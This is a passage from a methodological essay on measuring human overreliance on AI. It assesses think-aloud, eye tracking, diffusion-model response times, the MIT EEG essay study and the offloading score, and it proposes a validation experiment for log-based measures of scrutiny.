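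Asking participants to think aloud can show whether they missed an error or noticed it and decided it didn't matter. But thinking aloud can disrupt the task, which is why Liu and colleagues left it out of their main study. It can also change the behaviour that researchers want to interpret, which may be one reason participants opened sources far more often in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study than in their online experiment.

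To measure whether thinking aloud changes how participants work, researchers can randomly assign half of them to work silently. If both groups paste, click and accept errors at similar rates, the spoken thoughts are a reasonable guide to what the silent group was doing. If the participants who think aloud check twice as much, their spoken thoughts reflect a more careful way of working than usual.

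In a replay interview, participants work undisturbed and then explain their actions while watching a recording. Their explanations can reveal that a ten-second pause was a phone call, or that someone who never opened a source already knew the answer. The method's weakness is that people may not remember what they were thinking, and will often give a sensible reason anyway.

Interviewers should replay some moments chosen at random as well as the suspicious pastes. If they replay only suspicious pastes, they cannot learn how often careful readers produce the same trace, which is the 50% in the opening example. They should also ask about all the moments before revealing which claims were false, because participants who already know may say that they had doubts all along.

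### Eye tracking, second tasks and response times

Eye tracking does not depend on what people remember. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, asked people to find faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds. A simulated AI classified each mould as faulty or not, and in half of the experiment a box also marked the supposed fault. When the AI correctly classified a mould as faulty but the box marked an intact area, participants made more errors than they did without a box. They also spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often.

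Müller and colleagues point out that someone may fail to report a fault because they never found it, because they looked at it without taking it in, or because they saw it and judged it harmless. Eye tracking can identify cases where the person never looked. Researchers would have to ask participants about the area afterwards to distinguish the other two. Müller and colleagues also found large differences between individuals, so an average may describe few of the participants.

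Gaze is harder to interpret when people look at text than when they look at chocolate, because a long look at a sentence could mean scrutiny, confusion or daydreaming. Eye movements are more informative when the reader has something to compare. If a reader looks at a price in the AI's summary, then at the same price in the source, and then back again, they are most likely checking the summary.

A second, simultaneous task measures how much attention people have to spare. Participants might review an AI's summary while pressing a key whenever they hear a tone. If they respond more slowly during the review than at rest, the review is taking up their attention. The delay could help show whether a long pause was hard thinking or idleness. It cannot show what the thinking was about, since someone may be working hard on the wording and ignoring the facts. Because the added workload may itself make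 people check less, the study also needs a comparison group without tones.

Response times are cheap to record but ambiguous on their own, because people can be quick through skill or carelessness. The diffusion model, a standard model of simple choices, can help to separate the two. It assumes that people gather noisy evidence until it reaches one of two limits, one for each answer. Two quantities matter most: *v*, how quickly useful evidence builds up, and *a*, the distance between the limits, which represents caution. If a person starts halfway between the limits and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

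chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*va*))

average decision time = (*a* ÷ 2*v*) × (1 − e^(−*va*)) ÷ (1 + e^(−*va*))

| Imaginary reviewer | Evidence rate *v* | Caution *a* | Right answers | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| Skilled | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.19 s |
| Hasty | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 s |

The skilled reviewer and the hasty one are almost equally fast, but only the hasty one has a problem that more caution would fix. The model can also set a person's starting point closer to the AI's answer than to the alternative, which would represent a leaning towards the AI before they have examined the case. This is close to what many researchers mean by automation bias.

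Researchers need many quick, similar decisions from each person to estimate these quantities. The model suits a task where people judge a long series of face pairs with an AI verdict for each, but not one where they spend 15 minutes writing a trip plan, reading, searching and changing their minds along the way.

### The MIT essay study and what EEG can separate

The most widely discussed attempt to observe thinking during AI use is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT released in 2025. They recorded EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp, while people wrote essays. Over three sessions, three groups of 18 people wrote with a language model, a search engine and no tool, respectively. In a fourth session, 18 participants from the language-model and no-tool groups swapped conditions. The researchers reported that the language-model group had the weakest connectivity,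 a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the scalp are related. They also reported that this group felt the least ownership of their essays and was worst at quoting from them. They concluded that prolonged use may impair cognitive engagement and learning.

Other researchers have repeated this interpretation. Welzel and Vincent, for example, describe the result as a sign that AI assistance immediately reduces cognitive effort.

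Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, object that lower brain connectivity need not mean less engagement. It could also reflect shifts of attention, a different strategy or lower motivation. The groups' tasks also differed, because a person writing alone has to find arguments and compose sentences, while a person with a chatbot may spend much of the time reading and writing prompts. Brain signals are expected to differ between composing and reading, and that difference does not show how carefully the AI users read.

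The study's size and statistics are further problems. Stanković and colleagues calculate that it needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even the more usual 80% would require about 100, nearly twice the 54 who took part. The study's EEG analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the researchers did not clearly explain how they chose them or corrected for their number. They also counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the count does not measure how active anyone's brain was. In one frequency band, the AI group had more such connections than the group without tools.

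The quoting results are easier to interpret but support a narrower claim. People who had used AI were worse at quoting their essays, as would be expected if they had composed less of the text. Stanković and colleagues add that AI-written sentences may be more complex, and that reciting a sentence is a poor test of understanding an argument. The search-engine group quoted as well as the group without tools, so using an external aid did not by itself impair this kind of memory. The results are reasonable evidence that these AI users remembered less of their wording, but weak evidence that AI had reduced their capacity to think.

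EEG would be more useful for studying overreliance if everyone did the same thing during the measurement. Researchers could show all participants the same AI paragraph and tell a randomly chosen half to check it against a source. If the signals differed reliably between the two halves, and did not differ in the same way between tired and rested readers, they could help identify checking in other sessions. Heart rate, sweating and pupil size need similar tests. For instance, pupils widen in dim light as well as with mental effort.

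### How the offloading score works

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, make one of the most explicit attempts to validate a measure based on logs. They aim to measure the fraction of a task's cognitive effort that a person hands to an AI. Software records clicks, keypresses and screenshots, and a language model turns the recording into a list of *n* steps. A second model picks out the steps that involved AI and replaces them with the steps an average person would have taken without it, so that the full list then has *m* steps.

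offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

Suppose a programmer takes ten steps, two of them with AI, and the model replaces each of those two with six human steps. The new list has 8 + 12 = 20 steps, so the score is (20 − 10) ÷ 20, or 0.5.

The score measures effort in steps, but choosing a database design in one step may take much more thought than copying settings into a file in many steps. The replacements also describe an average user, although an expert might have needed one step where a beginner needed ten. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

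Twenty participants each rated, on a five-point scale, how plausible the replacement steps were in five examples from their own work. Over 85% of the examples received a 3 or more, which counts the neutral midpoint as plausible. Just over 60% received a 4 or 5.

In another check, the invented workflows resembled real human workflows for the same task more than those for other tasks, which suggests that the model's invented steps are on the right subject. But the score depends on how many steps the model invents, and a list twice as long could pass the same check. For a person who used AI in 16.4% of their steps, the score would be 0.45 if each of those steps stood for six human steps and 0.64 if each stood for twelve.

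To test whether the score falls when people use less AI, the researchers also replaced 5%, 10% and 20% of the AI-assisted steps with the hypothetical human steps their method had generated. The average score fell by 6.9%, 9.0% and 12.9%. The formula makes such a fall almost inevitable. In the example of the programmer, replacing one of the two AI steps raises *n* from 10 to 15 and leaves *m* at 20, so the score drops from 0.5 to 0.25. The test confirms that the program calculates the score as intended, but it provides no evidence about anyone's thinking.

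Scores stayed much the same when Padmakumar and colleagues reworded some steps or used a different model to invent the replacements. They cite Campbell and Fiske as the basis for these checks, but by Campbell and Fiske's own distinction the checks are mainly evidence of reliability. A test of convergent validity would compare the score with a measure obtained by a very different method. Participants' estimates of what percentage of the thinking they had done themselves, which the researchers also collected, could serve as that measure.

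### Forty developers and two time limits

The main test was an experiment in which 40 freelance programmers built small web applications, such as a break timer or a recipe finder, with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Padmakumar and colleagues expected a valid measure of reliance to be higher under the shorter limit. The average was higher, at 0.451 with one hour compared with 0.308 with four (p = 0.018).

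This is what Cronbach and Meehl would call a test of group differences. Passing it supports the score less strongly than failing would have counted against it, because a measure of haste would also have passed. The test also rests on the assumption that time pressure makes people hand over more mental work to the AI. Most earlier studies of time pressure instead measured how often people took an AI's advice, and their results were mixed.

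Padmakumar and colleagues report that four simpler measures did not differ significantly between the groups: the share of code that came from AI (p = 0.072), the time spent using AI, the number of interactions with it, and participants' ratings of mental demand. But a p-value below 0.05 for one measure and just above it for another does not show that the first measure is better. The researchers also report correlations with the time limit of 0.37 for the offloading score and 0.17 for the share of code, but with 40 people, these are too uncertain to rank with confidence.

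An even simpler measure, the share of steps that involved AI, did differ between the groups, at 16.4% with one hour and 9.7% with four (p = 0.03). This figure appears in the description of the data but not in the comparison with other measures, although it may account for most of the reported result. If every AI-assisted step replaced six human steps in both groups, the shares alone would give scores of 0.45 and 0.33, close to the reported 0.451 and 0.308. This calculation is rough because it uses group averages, but it suggests that the invented workflows added little to a plain count of AI-assisted steps.

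The groups also took almost the same number of AI-assisted steps, 17 with one hour and 18 with four, but the four-hour group took more steps without AI, 157 compared with 132. People with more time may therefore have used AI about as much and then done more work of their own. This counts as less offloading if offloading is defined as the share of work handed to AI, but not clearly if it is defined as the amount.

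The researchers then tested whether participants with higher offloading scores understood their finished programs less well. Each participant answered ten questions about how their own code worked, and a language model graded the answers against the code. Across all participants, the correlation between the offloading score and this recall measure was −0.145. With 40 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.44 and 0.17, so the data are compatible with no relationship.

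Padmakumar and colleagues plotted the results and identified a group with moderate to high scores and good recall, about 30% of the participants. Without this group, the correlation was −0.440, compared with −0.145 for all participants. Removing people from that corner of the plot would strengthen a negative correlation whatever the reason for their results. If two normally distributed scores were unrelated, dropping everyone who was above average on both would produce a correlation of about −0.3. The two published figures may also use different versions of the recall measure, since the −0.145 is based only on whether each person reached a pass mark.

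Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the people in this group used AI to learn. Five of 11 said they had used it for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the model. This hypothesis is sensible, and it matters because handing over work to learn from the result is different from handing it over to avoid thinking. To test it, researchers would need to use questions asked before the task to identify the learners, then check whether the score predicts poor recall only among the others.

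### Correlate, indicator or measure

Researchers should match their description of a trace to the evidence they have for it. The table sets out three grades of description, each of which also requires the evidence for those listed above it.

| Grade | Evidence required | Example of a justified claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate | The trace goes with independent evidence of the mental state, in people and tasks that researchers did not use to find the pattern | People who paste without editing tend to compare fewer claims with the source |
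| Indicator | Researchers know how often the trace occurs with and without the state in this setting, the ratio is at least 3, and the named rivals do not explain it | This kind of paste raises the chance of shallow reading from 30% to 60% |
| Measure | Changing the state changes the trace, changing the rivals alone does not, very different methods agree, and the size of the error is known | This score shows how closely someone checked the text, within a stated margin |

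The minimum ratio of 3 comes from the convention for Bayes factors, but the minimum should depend on the consequences of using the indicator. A weaker indicator may justify a discreet reminder to check a figure, but an employer would need a much stronger one before questioning someone's diligence.

Liu and colleagues' five patterns have not yet reached the first grade for any mental state, because the researchers linked them to accepted errors and had little independent evidence of what participants were thinking. The offloading score is related to time limits and the amount of AI use, but its link with understanding is still unclear. Müller and colleagues' measure of whether participants looked at a fault is better supported, but only as evidence that someone did or did not inspect the right place.

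One experiment could test whether a trace deserves the top grade. Suppose 240 people write short briefings from AI summaries, with the source documents on the same screen. Each works on ten summaries from a pool of 60. The trace is whether they open the passage behind a claim before using that claim, and the construct is scrutiny, defined as comparing the claim with its source. The researchers randomly vary three things, independently of one another:

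- whether an expert has already checked and corrected the summary, which they truthfully tell participants and which reduces the need for scrutiny;
- whether the deadline is tight or generous;
- whether the summary is already in the required style or needs rewriting.

An eye tracker records whether participants look from a claim to the matching words in the source. Afterwards, participants answer questions about the documents without AI, as Peh and colleagues recommend, to test their own understanding. The researchers compare behaviour only on claims that are correct and identically worded in both versions of a summary, so that differences in the text cannot explain the result. With 120 participants on each side of every comparison, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation.

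If opening the passage measures scrutiny, people should open it less often when an expert has checked the summary, and about equally often whether or not the summary's style needs work. A tight deadline should reduce openings only to the extent that the eye tracker also shows people comparing the summary with the passage less. Logged openings should agree more closely with the eye-tracking data than with typing speed or the amount of editing. Comparing the log with the eye-tracking data would also show how often people open the passage without reading it, which gives the measure's margin of error.

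Telling people that an expert has checked a text might, for reasons unrelated to scrutiny, change how often they click. The researchers could therefore run a second version in which they pay some participants for each contradiction they find, and see whether the trace and the eye movements again change together. They would then have to repeat the test with new people and a different task, such as reviewing code.

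The same experiment could test pasting without editing as a measure of checking, since the log already records it. The measure would probably fail, because people would edit more whenever the style was wrong, however closely they had checked the facts.
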